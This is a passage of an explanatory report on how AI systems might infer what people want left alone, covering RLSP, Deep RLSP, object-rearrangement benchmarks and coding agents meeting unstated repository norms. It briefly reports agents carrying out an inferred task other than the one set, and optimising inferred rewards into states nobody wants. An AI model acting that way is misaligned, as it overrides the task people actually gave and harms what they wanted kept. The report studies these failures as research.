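This is the probability that Alice began where that past begins, multiplied at every step by the probability that she chose the action in question and the probability that the world responded as it did. Many pasts may end in the state the robot sees, which Shah and colleagues call s₀. The probability of s₀ is the sum over all of them:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ)

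Suppose Alice's room has one vase, and at each of ten steps she can walk round it or through it. Both routes are the same length. The vase will be whole at the end only if she walks round it all ten times. The table shows how probable that is for different weights Alice might give to a broken vase.

| Weight on a broken vase | Probability that the vase survives ten steps |
|---|---|
| +1 | less than 1 in 10 million |
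| 0 | 0.1% |
| −1 | 43% |
| −2 | 84% |
| −3 | 95% |

An intact vase is therefore strong evidence that Alice dislikes broken vases, but poor evidence of how much. The probability of finding the vase intact keeps rising as the weight on broken vases falls, so a weight of −300 would fit even better than −3. Shah and colleagues deal with this by adding a prior, a bell curve centred on zero, which makes extreme weights less probable from the start.

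Jeon and colleagues describe a more direct calculation, which treats the present state as something people chose from all the states they could have produced. In their example, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet, and the carpet is pristine. People must have avoided walking on it, so the robot should too. Under this approach, the probability of a state depends on the average reward of the pasts that lead to it:

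P(s) ∝ exp(β × average reward of the pasts that end in s)

Jeon and colleagues note that this is almost the same as the original method. But the average weights every past equally, including those in which Alice wandered aimlessly, whereas RLSP gives more weight to pasts that a person with her wishes would probably choose.

### Improving the guess

RLSP finds the weights by gradient ascent. It starts with a guess, calculates which small change would raise the probability of s₀ fastest, makes that change and repeats. The direction of the change is

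∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | s₀, θ) ∇ ln p(past | θ).

For each past, the robot works out how to adjust the weights to make that past more likely. It then averages these adjustments, giving more influence to pasts that are more probable given the present state and the current guess. When every action has a certain result, the adjustment for a single past is simple:

∇ ln p(past | θ) = features along that past − features expected from the same start

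In the example of the single vase, suppose the first guess for the weight is 0. An Alice who didn't care about the vase would soon walk into it, and on average it would be broken for nine of the ten steps. In the only past that fits the evidence, it is never broken. The difference is 0 − 9 = −9, so the robot lowers the weight. At a weight of −1, the expected number of steps with a broken vase is 1.9, so the downward push is weaker. The prior pushes the weight back towards zero. If the prior's bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, the two pushes balance at about −1.16.

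When the results of an action are uncertain, the robot also has to allow for luck. Alice could not have known which result she would get, so a lucky one is no evidence that she wanted it. RLSP builds on a method of inverse reinforcement learning (working out a reward function from behaviour) that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010. That method does not correct for luck. Luck averages out over many demonstrations but not with a single state, so Shah and colleagues derived an exact formula that includes the correction.

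If Alice has five possible actions at each step, she could spend 20 steps in about 95 trillion ways, which is too many possible pasts to list. RLSP uses dynamic programming, which goes through the steps one at a time and keeps running totals for each state instead of each path. With 1,000 states, a sweep through the 20 steps involves about 100,000 combinations of state, action and time, which a computer can handle easily. But this works only if the program can list every state, so Lindner and Shah later developed Deep RLSP for more complex tasks.

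Shah and colleagues also tried an algorithm that samples many sets of weights in proportion to their probability, instead of searching for the single best set. It was slower and noisier, so they did not test it further. However, the samples would show which weights are still uncertain, and a robot could then ask Alice about those.

### Adding the request

Because of the status quo bias, a robot that followed only the inferred reward would usually stand still. To get anything done, Shah and colleagues add the reward that the designer specified for the task:

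θ(final) = θ(Alice) + λ θ(specified)

The number λ sets how much the request counts compared with what the robot has inferred. Suppose the inferred weight on a broken vase is −1.16 per step, and the designer gives the robot one point for each step it spends at a door. Walking through the vase gets the robot to the door two steps sooner but leaves the vase broken for ten steps. The robot gains 2λ and loses 11.6, so it will break the vase if λ is above 5.8.

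An algorithm can't determine λ from the state of the room. The size of the inferred weights depends partly on how reliably Alice acts, and the size of the specified weights depends on whatever number the designer wrote down. Shah and colleagues tuned λ for their tests, along with the matching setting for the methods they compared with RLSP. That kind of tuning isn't possible in a real storeroom, where no one knows the true reward.

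They also tried using the specified reward as the centre of the prior, so that the robot starts by supposing that Alice probably wants what the request says and then revises this using s₀. This seems more principled than adding the two rewards, but Alice is asking for a change to a room she has already arranged to suit herself, so the robot should expect her request to differ from the wishes that produced the room. In the tests the two methods did about equally well, though adding the rewards was perhaps slightly more robust.

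Another difficulty is that the inferred reward includes Alice's own task. If she was on her way to the black door, the robot may infer that being at the black door is good, even though she has asked it to go to the purple one. Shah and colleagues suggest splitting the inferred reward into Alice's own task and the things she wants left alone, and keeping only the second. To do this, the robot would need to see how different tasks affect the room, because a preference that stays the same across tasks is probably about what to leave alone.

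Shah and Krasheninnikov describe adding the two rewards as a simple heuristic. When the rewards conflict outright, as with the messy bedroom, they would ideally have the robot notice the conflict and ask Alice what to do. Shah's dissertation develops this idea, with a robot that has to maximise a reward function only the human knows. The robot uses what it infers from the room as a starting belief about that function, which it can revise as it interacts with the human.

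### The gridworld tests

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three simpler methods. The first follows only the specified reward. The second adds a penalty for any change in the features from their starting values, much like the crude penalty Amodei and colleagues had warned about. The third, relative reachability, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. In these tests, the robot knew where Alice had started.

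| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | succeeds in part | succeeds in part | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
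| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the room with a vase, the specified reward is only for reaching the purple door, so a robot that follows it takes the shortest route and breaks the vase. The two penalties prevent this because breaking the vase changes the room and can't be undone. RLSP prevents it by inferring that Alice dislikes broken vases. It also mistakenly gives carpets a small positive weight, because the routes she could have taken usually cross one, but this mistake is harmless here.

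The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalized for change steps on it immediately, because breaking the train stops it from changing position. Relative reachability protects the train because breaking it is irreversible. RLSP gives a negative weight to breaking the train but no weight to its position, because the position doesn't help explain what Alice did.

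The apple test has three trees, a basket holding two apples, and a specified reward of zero. The robot should infer that Alice wants apples. Because the specified reward is zero, the first method rates all behaviour equally, and neither penalty gives the robot a reason to pick apples. RLSP infers that apples belong in the basket, so the robot harvests more. RLSP also gives a small positive weight to carrying apples, but the robot still puts them down.

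In the battery test, the train can't break, but it stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice began with two batteries and has already used one. The specified reward covers both the door and a running train in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version. Both penalties count using up a battery as damage. With either penalty, the agent completes the easy version's task only if the penalty is small, and it lets the train stop in the hard version. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run, so it delivers the remaining battery in both versions.

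RLSP also infers that Alice dislikes batteries, because she has one fewer than before. A person who wanted the train to run would have left nearly the same evidence as one who wanted to get rid of a battery. In this small world, the robot puts the battery in the train in either case, but if the room had a bin, the two wishes might lead it to act differently.

Shah and colleagues designed these environments to bring out RLSP's properties, so its success in five of six tests does not indicate how often it would succeed elsewhere. The tests do show that RLSP can use a single state to distinguish a welcome side effect from an unwelcome one, a distinction neither penalty could make. But it is not clear that a robot should act on every wish it infers. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, it might carry out an inferred task rather than the one Alice set. For example, an agent asked to free some floor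 space might re-sort the costumes instead.

### The far-away vase

In the test that RLSP fails, Alice starts in the bottom left corner and walks to the black door. The vase is nowhere near her route, but it is on the robot's route to the purple door. RLSP infers almost no weight on broken vases, so the robot walks through the vase. Both penalties protect the vase because they depend on what the robot changes, not on what Alice did.

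RLSP's inference is reasonable given the evidence. Alice would have had to make a long detour to break the vase, and she was unlikely to do that whether or not she cared about the vase. The intact vase is about equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Shah and colleagues then stopped telling the robot where Alice had started and had it treat every possible starting state as equally likely. The robot still walked round the vase. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest route to the black door would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase is some evidence that she avoided it. Suppose there is a one in five chance that she started at the purple door, and that someone indifferent to the vase would break it on nine out of ten walks from there. The vase would then always be intact if Alice cared about it, and intact 82% of the time if she didn't,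 which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.22. That is weak evidence, but it may be enough if walking round the vase adds very little to the robot's route.

Oddly, the robot does better when it doesn't know where Alice started. She started in the corner and never had to avoid the vase, but the uncertain robot treats the intact vase as some evidence that she was careful. This works in the test because she does want the vase intact. The robot would also have protected the vase if she had wanted it gone but never got round to removing it. This uncertainty makes the robot more cautious about objects that people could have damaged, which is a sensible default but gives it no new information about Alice.

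Uncertainty about the start made less difference in the other tests. The robot inferred a weaker dislike of broken vases in the first room, because many of Alice's possible routes went nowhere near the vase. It no longer mistakenly inferred a preference for carpets, because it stopped relying on a few routes that happened to cross them. It still harvested apples and delivered the battery.

The problem of the far-away vase is likely to be common outside gridworlds. People often ask for help with jobs they have not done themselves, and those jobs can take an agent to places their own work never took them. For example, a keyholder who only ever fetches chairs from beside the door has shown nothing about what she wants at the back of the storeroom, where an agent looking for floor space will go.

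### How long Alice has been acting

The robot also has to assume a value for T, the number of steps Alice has been acting. If it assumes too few, it learns little, because someone who has taken only one or two steps could have been pursuing almost any goal. In the single-vase example, with the same prior, RLSP would infer a weight of −0.40 if it assumed one step, −0.73 for two and −1.16 for ten. Assuming 100 steps would move the weight only to −1.17, because the prior makes more extreme weights unlikely.

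If the robot overestimates how many steps Alice had, this has little effect on what it infers about things to avoid. The longer a vase has survived, the more likely it is that Alice has been careful. Inferences about tasks are affected more. If Alice had 100 steps and the basket has only two apples, she can't have wanted apples very much. In the battery test, the train's state means that Alice must have put a battery in it two steps before the robot arrived. A robot that assumes 100 steps has to conclude that she waited until the 98th step, which hardly any reward function would explain.

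Shah and colleagues found that when T was wrong, RLSP's performance fell gradually towards the level achieved with the specified reward alone, so using it did no harm. They warn that this may be specific to their gridworlds. People's real plans are long and have many stages, and a robot that considers only the last stage may misjudge the plan's purpose.

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, call RLSP "highly sensitive" to T. Their method doesn't need T because it considers pasts of every length. It also allows that the person may be partway through a journey when observed, and assumes that the snapshot is equally likely to come from any point along the way.

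To make this practical, Chandra and colleagues borrowed a technique from computer graphics, where programs trace rays of light backwards from the camera because most of the light that leaves a lamp never reaches the camera. Their method traces a person's possible paths backwards from where she is now. An earlier method simulated paths forwards and discarded those that missed the observed state. In a seven-by-seven grid, it needed over 300,000 simulated paths for each possible goal, while the new method got comparable results with ten.

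The method's conclusions also agreed well with those of 200 human participants. In one task, someone had to leave before they finished spelling a word with lettered blocks, and the participants judged which blocks that person had touched. Similar information about the contents of a storeroom would be useful to an agent working there. But the method mostly infers a single goal that a person is working towards, so it would need to be extended to infer a list of things they want left alone.

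### Dust, moving boxes and oxygen

Even with the right T, RLSP can infer the wrong preferences from a state if its model of the world is wrong. Shah gives the example of a robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones but whose model doesn't include dust settling by itself. The robot therefore attributes the dust to Alice's actions and concludes that she wants her vases dusty.

A robot that knew nothing about how the world works could only look for patterns in the present state and try to preserve them. Shah points out that most cliffs have no warning signs nearby, so this robot might stop people from putting them up.

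RLSP can also mistake a temporary state for one that people want. If the robot arrives the day before Alice moves house, it may infer that she loves having boxes in her living room. RLSP treats the observed state as the end of Alice's activity, with no later steps in which the boxes could be useful, so it infers that she wants them for their own sake. Shah says there was no good reason for this assumption. The team took it from the earlier method of inverse reinforcement learning, where it makes more sense because a demonstration ends. They noticed the problem when the work was nearly finished, and kept the assumption because the algorithm worked well enough. In the storeroom, an agent that arrived the morning after a play closed might conclude that the drama group likes to keep broken scenery by the door.

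RLSP can also miss preferences that people certainly have. Shah and colleagues observe that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, even though they didn't put it there and it remains despite their actions. A simulation of people's past actions can therefore account for the oxygen without assuming that people want it. People evolved to suit the air, and RLSP can detect only how people have changed the world to suit themselves. Shah adds that the algorithm might even infer that people want more carbon dioxide, since their actions keep producing it.

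If the algorithm wrongly inferred that people want dusty vases, the robot would just leave the vases undusted. Failing to infer that people want oxygen would be far more serious if the robot were powerful enough to affect the atmosphere, because the inferred reward would include no penalty for removing it. Shah and colleagues think this problem matters little for household robots but could be important for more capable systems.

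All of these examples also assume that one person produced the state, which is seldom true of a shared system.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Boltzmann rationality allows for random mistakes, but people's mistakes often follow a pattern. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because she can't see the one at the top. A program that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational infers that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one, since otherwise she would have gone to the top. In the experiments, the program's inferences were much worse when it assumed the wrong kind of irrationality than when it had the correct model of the person's irrationality, whatever kind it was.

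People also learn what they want over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality doesn't describe this, because it models someone who knows what she wants but fails to get it. The paper adds a separate assumption that her estimates of the reward get closer to the truth over time. RLSP makes no such assumption. If a playgroup had just joined the hall and was trying out places for its chairs, RLSP would infer that the group had firm preferences and acted on them rather badly.

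The robot may also be wrong about what a person could have done. In the worst case that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers, the robot wrongly believes that a person picked her worst option, so it moves towards the opposite of her true reward. RLSP can make the same kind of error because it compares what Alice did with everything it assumes she could have done.

It is still uncertain how much these errors matter in general. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove that small errors in a model of human behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they had to construct special biases to get this result. Under assumptions they regard as reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a more accurate model of people gives a better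 guarantee. They checked this in control tasks with simulated and human data. This is encouraging for RLSP, but the result doesn't cover mistakes about the world, such as not knowing where dust comes from.

### What the inferred reward is for

Shah has said that an AI system should not adopt the inferred preferences as its utility function, the measure of everything it tries to achieve. One reason is that a system can't do better than the people it learns from unless it has a good model of their mistakes. Without one, it has to treat whatever they did as close to the best they could have done, and it will mostly leave the world as it is. Shah's more modest aim was for RLSP to prevent some bad outcomes and help a system learn what people want without requiring more human supervision.

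A commenter asked Shah how RLSP compares with large-scale inverse reinforcement learning, for instance with recording devices attached to many people for months or years. Shah replied that if both methods covered the same year, the recordings should work better because they contain far more data. The commenter suggested comparing methods that cost the same, since recording people for longer is expensive, having RLSP consider a longer past might be cheap, and extra recordings would eventually add little.

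Shah still expected the recordings to do better than RLSP, but guessed that both methods would do badly. The rewards RLSP infers might be harder for a system to exploit, because they tend to favour keeping things as they are. But Shah thought RLSP was much more fragile, since slight errors in its features, the actions it considers or its model of how the world works would cause large errors in what it infers.

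## Can the inference work without a hand-built model of the world?

RLSP needs a programmer to give it a list of features and an exact description of what every action does. That is feasible for a gridworld with one vase, but hardly for a storeroom. Researchers have tried two ways around this problem. One uses a program that learns the features, and part of how the world works, from recorded data, then simulates the past much as RLSP does. The other skips the simulation and asks a language model where things belong, since the model has learned from text how people usually arrange them.

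### Simulating backwards

Lindner and Shah took the first approach in 2021 with Deep RLSP. They tested it mainly on simulated bodies, such as a pole that has to stay balanced on a moving cart and the half-cheetah, a runner with one front leg and one back leg. Each body's state consists of the positions and speeds of its parts, which vary continuously, so no program can list all the states.

Deep RLSP learns its features with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that encodes each state as a set of numbers (30 in these tests) and learns to rebuild the state from them. The network usually trains on recordings of the body moving at random. Lindner and Shah had the program learn the features separately from the reward, because a single observed state contains too little information to learn both together. Learning them together would probably produce a degenerate reward that values only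 the observed state.

Features learned in this way describe whatever varies in the recordings, which may not be what people care about. In the gridworlds, for example, nothing distinguishes the two doors from other locations. Lindner and Shah did not expect the network to single them out, so they gave Deep RLSP the hand-written features for those tests. With these features, Deep RLSP behaved as RLSP had, and also learned nothing significant about the far-away vase.

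To simulate the past, the program has to estimate at each step what the person probably just did and what the world looked like before she did it. It learns to do this from forward simulations, where it knows what came before each state. It then improves its guess at the reward by repeating three steps:

1. Start from the observed state, simulate backwards, and add up the features along the way.
2. Start from the earliest state reached, simulate forwards a person who acts on the current guess, and add up the features again.
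3. Change the weights in proportion to the first total minus the second.

When the vase is intact, this works much as it does in RLSP. The vase stays whole throughout the backward simulation. But if the current guess is that Alice likes breaking vases, she breaks it in the forward simulation, so the weight on broken vases falls. The weights stop changing once the two simulations match.

This approach is less precise than RLSP. Deep RLSP omits the correction for luck, which takes a lot of computation and averages out to zero. It also makes little use of where the person started. If Alice is walking out of San Francisco airport, a good guess about her flight depends on whether she set off from New York or Tokyo, but the backward models train on journeys from many starting points. However, Deep RLSP is much less sensitive to T, the assumed number of steps. Lindner and Shah start T at one and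 raise it to ten during training. Raising it to 30 made the results worse, probably because errors build up with each step back.

Deep RLSP still needs a simulator for the forward steps. When Lindner and Shah replaced the simulator with a learned model, the program found rewards that worked in the model but not in the actual environment. Chandra and colleagues, who also trace paths backwards, assume that the program already has the rules of the world. An agent in a storeroom has no simulator of the hall, and the room's history is much longer than ten steps.

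### When the past matters

To test Deep RLSP, Lindner and Shah trained a controller for each body on the true reward and took snapshots of the body in action. They gave Deep RLSP only the snapshots. They compared it with a simpler method that ignores the past, averages the features of the snapshots, and rewards states whose features point in the same direction as that average. They also tested GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which copies demonstrations. Besides the snapshots, they gave it the action taken in each one and the state that followed. The table shows the scores with ten snapshots, averaged over three runs.

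| Task | Controller trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Averaging | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Run forward | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Run backward | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hop | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

At running backward, averaging reached 96% of the trained controller's score and Deep RLSP only 59%. Lindner and Shah suggest that a single state specifies running very well. A snapshot of the half-cheetah includes its speed and direction, so rewarding more of the same produces running. A balanced pole is nearly upright and nearly still, so rewarding more of the same does not favor any particular direction, which may be why averaging fails there.

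With one snapshot of the pole, Deep RLSP scored 303 and averaging scored 6, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The standard error of the 303 is 299, so one of the three runs scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing. Lindner and Shah also had to add recordings of an expert balancing the pole to the training data, because under random movements the pole falls too quickly for the program to learn what balance looks like.

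The gridworlds show more clearly why the past can matter. In the battery test, Alice has one battery left, and averaging implies that batteries should not be used up. Simulating the past shows that the missing battery went into the train. In the apple test, averaging rewards the robot for staying where Alice was standing as well as for filling the basket, so the robot avoids the farthest tree.

An agent can therefore do well by copying the present state if the person wanted nearly everything distinctive about it. The agent needs to simulate the past if the state also reflects what people gave up to get what they wanted, or things that happened by themselves. A storeroom mixes wanted and unwanted features, so an agent that averaged them might try to preserve the dust on the costume rail along with the order of the costumes.

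Lindner and Shah also tried two skills with no obvious score. From one snapshot of the half-cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. The low joint speeds in the snapshot showed that the body was not in the middle of a flip. A snapshot of a jump gives less information about the movements before and after that moment, and Deep RLSP needed 50 snapshots to match the original jump closely. Averaging produced nothing like either skill.

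However, when Lindner and Shah trained new controllers to maximise the rewards that Deep RLSP had inferred for these skills, the behaviour got worse. The jumps became very erratic, and the balancing body tended to fall or flip forwards. The inferred rewards worked only when the controller did not optimise them too strongly. This would be a serious weakness in an agent that used such a reward to decide what to leave alone, because a capable agent might find states of the room that score well but nobody wants. Lindner and Shah believe Deep RLSP can help agents avoid side effects, but they tested this only in the gridworlds, with hand-written features.

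### How far general knowledge goes

A language model has learned from text that dust settles by itself, and it can suggest a place for a tin of paint without simulating anyone's past. But general knowledge about homes may be a poor guide to a particular one. *Break Out the Silverware* (Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman, 2025) collected photographs of 74 people's kitchens and recorded where the owners kept things such as bottle openers and painkillers. Three people who did not know the kitchens guessed the right drawer or cupboard in 27% to 38% of 100 cases. The best program, which described each cupboard in words and used a language model to choose one, was right in 23%, and random choice was right in 6%. The language models were GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, and current ones would probably do better, but the human scores suggest that people keep many things in places a stranger could not work out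 from convention.

People also disagree about where things should go. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, had 63 people arrange household objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. They compared layouts using the Jaccard index, which is the number of placements two layouts share divided by the number of distinct placements across both. The average was 0.27, which means that two people arranging ten objects would put about four of them in the same place. Agreement was higher in the kitchen (0.33) than in the living room (0.22), probably because an object's use more often determines where it goes in a kitchen.

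In half of the tasks, participants began with an existing layout and changed it into one they preferred. Their final layouts were about as varied as the ones they made from scratch. So the starting layout was a poor guide to what they wanted, which makes sense because they hadn't made it.

### What a half-arranged room adds

*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) introduces PARSEC, a test that compares two sources of evidence for predicting where a particular person will put something: how the person has arranged things before, and what is already in place. Each of 72 online workers arranged six sets of objects in one setting, such as a fridge, a pantry or a display shelf. Programs were then given a finished arrangement with some objects removed and had to put them back where the worker had.

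The program ContextSortLM has GPT-4 write rules for each of the worker's other five arrangements and then merge them into one summary. The summary can list several acceptable places for an object, because people often don't mind which of two shelves it goes on. The program then decides where the missing objects go, taking account of those still in place.

| Program | Evidence about the worker | Objects placed as the worker had |
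|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Five past arrangements and the objects in place | 59% |
| APRICOT, without the questions it usually asks users | Five past arrangements and the objects in place | 53% |
| TidyBot | One past arrangement | 44% |
| ConSOR | The objects in place | 31–37% |

Ramachandruni and Chernova conclude that programs do better with both past arrangements and the objects already in place as evidence. That is plausible, but the comparison does not show how much the objects in place contribute, because the programs also differed in other ways. TidyBot was given one past arrangement instead of five, and ConSOR, unlike the others, does not use a large language model. ConSOR did about as well as TidyBot when the furniture was already fairly full, which suggests that a nearly finished arrangement can be as informative as one past example.

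Later work casts doubt on how much the language model contributed. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) trained a small model for each PARSEC worker on only the five past arrangements. These models started with no general knowledge of objects or homes, and they also scored 59%. Passing their uncertain decisions to the language model raised the score to 61%. General knowledge may be more useful when a program has seen fewer examples of a person's habits, or none.

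Collin and Ayub also created a harder test with whole rooms and some objects that the program should leave out. When the number of objects already correctly placed rose from five to ten, the small model's score rose from 30% to 37%, while the language-model method's score fell from 25% to 24%. Some of the small model's gain may come from the test's design. When more objects are already in place, a larger share of the remaining ones should be left out, and the small model was better at leaving things out (56% correct against 22%). The people in this test were characters played by a language model, such as one who keeps everything on display, so the test measures how well one program predicts another.

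The most recent of these systems relies entirely on what the robot sees. In *OMAR*, Kreis, Menon and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5.6 Sol to choose where a robot arm should put an unfamiliar object on a shelf. The robot looks at the shelf from several angles and records what each object contains, how it is packaged and which way up it is. The language model then ranks places for the new object. On 300 simulated shelves, these choices scored 58% to 63% for "semantic fit", compared with 45% to 53% for a method that considered only where the object would physically fit.

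Semantic fit measures how much the new object resembles up to three of its nearest neighbours. A program generated the shelves and tended to put objects of the same category together. The scores therefore show that the system can recognise and continue a pattern, but no person arranged these shelves, so there was no preference to infer.

### Continuing a pattern and inferring a preference

A program that puts a jar back among the other jars has predicted where the jar's owner would put it. It may not be able to predict whether she would mind if the jar were somewhere else or missing, which is what an agent needs to predict before it clears a storeroom.

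Accuracy scores don't show this difference because they count every misplaced object equally. Fashae and colleagues built a planner that used four participants' answers to a questionnaire, along with other people's layouts, to predict where each participant would put ten objects. It got 40% to 90% of them right. For one participant, it put a magazine on the side table instead of the coffee table and a throw pillow in a decorative bowl instead of on the sofa. Each counts as one error, though most people would probably object more to the pillow.

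Ramachandruni and Chernova found similar differences when they asked 108 people to judge how well the programs had followed a worker's preferences. The judges tolerated most variations in placement but objected when irrelevant objects took up an easily reached shelf or a place with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. Their judgments come closer to measuring what people mind, although they were guessing on someone else's behalf.

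Following convention also does not guarantee that people will be satisfied. Fashae and colleagues asked participants how far they had relied on various considerations and how satisfied they were with the result. Participants who relied one standard deviation more on fitting objects to the space had about three times the odds of reporting greater satisfaction, and the result was similar for grouping related objects. For putting things where most people would expect them, the odds were 1.6 times as high, which was not statistically significant. Fashae and colleagues suggest that common sense mainly rules out bad placements and leaves people to choose among the rest for other reasons. For instance, one participant preferred to keep spices in a drawer because of height, a reason that a photograph of the drawer would not show.

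These tests also ask programs to add things, whereas the storeroom agent has to remove some. Suppose the clinic's screens lean beside a few pieces of painted scenery. A program could infer that tall, flat things go in that corner and correctly put the next piece of scenery there without determining whether anyone still needs the screens.

An agent could still use general knowledge to infer preferences by estimating what people would do if they didn't care. Suppose 70% of indifferent people would stack chairs by the door, as would 90% of those who care where the chairs go. Finding the chairs there gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 in favour of caring. But if only 5% of indifferent people would put paint on the top shelf, compared with 90% of those who want it out of children's reach, finding it there gives a ratio of 18. A language model might supply reasonable estimates of the 70% and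 the 5%. On this approach, unusual placements are often the best evidence of a preference, whereas a program that only follows convention would correct them.

An unusual placement can also be a mistake. Ramachandruni and Chernova note that ContextSortLM is easily misled by stray objects, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge. If the mug is there in only one of six arrangements, someone probably left it by mistake, but if it is there in five, somebody probably wants it cold. An agent with a single photograph can't make this comparison, so it has to look for other signs, such as a label or a cleared space around the mug.

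The way objects are arranged may not show everything that matters about them. *EgoAsk* (2026), a paper on how people can teach household robots about their belongings, distinguishes preferences about where things go from knowledge of who owns an object, what it means to them and what they use it for. Robots can learn the placement preferences from past and present arrangements, but the positions of two identical vases on a shelf may not show that one was a wedding present.

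Another solution is to tell the robot what people want. In the tidying task of *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a "household memory" specifies where belongings go, and the robot must not disturb anything already in the right place. This tests whether a robot can respect wishes that somebody has written down, but nobody has written them down for the storeroom.

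## Do current software agents keep what nobody told them to keep?

Programmers leave a better record of their choices than the users of a storeroom do. A code repository holds a program's files and a history of every saved change, usually with a date, a name and a short message. Most repositories also contain tests, which check whether the program still behaves as expected, and comments, which explain the code to other programmers. Coding agents, language models that can read files, edit them and run commands, now change these repositories every day. Researchers can compare the files before and after an agent's changes, so most of the evidence about whether agents keep things that nobody mentioned comes from software.

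### From repeated code to a convention

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoNorm, a program that works out a repository's conventions before an agent starts on any task. Each convention, or norm, consists of a rule, the files it covers, when it applies, and any exceptions.

Some norms are written down. The contributor guide for Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages, requires an entry in the list of changes whenever someone alters the code. RepoNorm only has to find that sentence and work out what it covers. Other norms show up only in what the code does, and RepoNorm has to do more to identify them. One of He and colleagues' examples concerns Jinja's filters, which are functions that transform a value in a template. RepoNorm handles them in six steps.

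1. It has a language model describe what each function does. The filter `first` takes the first item from a list, and `random` takes any item. Given an empty list, both return a special "undefined" value, although their code differs.
2. It proposes a norm: every filter that reduces a list to a single value returns "undefined" when the list is empty.
3. It lists all the functions in the file that contains the filters, and inspects either all of them or a sample. The filters `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` support the norm. But `sum` returns zero for an empty list and `join` returns an empty piece of text, so they are counterexamples.
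4. It narrows the norm to filters that select an item from the list, then checks again. This excludes `sum` and `join`, which combine items instead of selecting one.
5. It searches the repository's history with a specific question. Some of these filters have a second version that can wait for slow data, and Jinja's developers once moved those versions into the same file as the ordinary ones. RepoNorm checks whether the "undefined" value survived that change, and it did.
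6. It accepts the norm, rejects it or sets it aside for review. Accepted norms go into a folder of notes, arranged by file, which a coding agent can consult.

Listing the functions before counting matters because a program that looked only for examples that fit its own proposal would usually find some. RepoNorm also avoids counting the same evidence twice. For example, the filters `min` and `max` share code, so their agreement reflects only one decision by a programmer.

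Narrowing is the riskiest step because a program that could narrow a norm without limit would eventually find a group of functions with no counterexamples, even if their similarity was an accident. RepoNorm allows one round of narrowing when it infers a norm and one more in the final check. It also labels a norm like this one "observed" rather than "required", because the evidence shows what the developers did but not whether they would object to a change.

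### Whether the conventions helped

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 programming tasks in six fairly small Python repositories, using three small, cheap models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. To score the results, they drew up a list of 160 norms without looking at RepoNorm's and wrote automatic checks for them. They measured an agent's compliance on a task as the share of applicable norms that its change satisfied, and DeepSeek scored highest.

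| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No notes | General documentation | RepoNorm's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with norms missing from the task description | 52% | 52% | 61% |
| Compliance with contribution norms, such as adding tests | 34% | 35% | 49% |
| Compliance with behavioural norms, such as staying compatible | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Tasks that passed every test | 60% | 67% | 69% |
| Tasks that passed every test and met every norm | 3% | 4% | 8% |

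Compliance with norms that the task description left out rose from 50% to 56% with Qwen and from 43% to 50% with Gemini. General documentation that another program had written about each repository made almost no difference. The agents apparently needed to know which facts about a repository placed obligations on them. The increases in tests passed were not statistically reliable.

The behavioural norms are the closest to a list of things to keep, and the agents had little room to improve on them. Most of RepoNorm's benefit came from contribution norms, which mainly specify what to add. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can be helped to satisfy unstated wishes than that they can be taught what to leave alone. The 96% also somewhat overstates how well the agents followed unstated norms, since it includes norms that the task description stated.

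In one of the failures, an agent preserved existing behavior only where the task description told it to. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into units for language models, repairs certain malformed characters before it processes a text, and a comment in the code explains why. DeepSeek, working without notes, had to add chunked processing. The task description told it to preserve the repair when it was not using chunks, and it did. But it left the repair out of the new chunking code, where the same characters could cause the same problem, and its change still passed all 18 tests.

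The share of tasks that met every norm is low partly because each task had eight or nine norms. With RepoNorm's notes, DeepSeek satisfied about 73% of the norms on a typical task. If it had an independent 73% chance of meeting each of eight norms, it would meet them all only 8% of the time.

RepoNorm also missed many norms. In a sample of those it accepted, 86% were correct in every detail, but together its accepted norms fully covered only 22% of the norms on the researchers' list. When a language model reviewed the doubtful cases and accepted more of them, coverage rose to 53% and accuracy fell to 75%. The larger set might be better for an agent deciding what to leave alone, because a false norm usually just makes the agent needlessly careful, while a missing one can lead to damage. The researchers did not test the larger set on the programming tasks.

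### Nearby code against written rules

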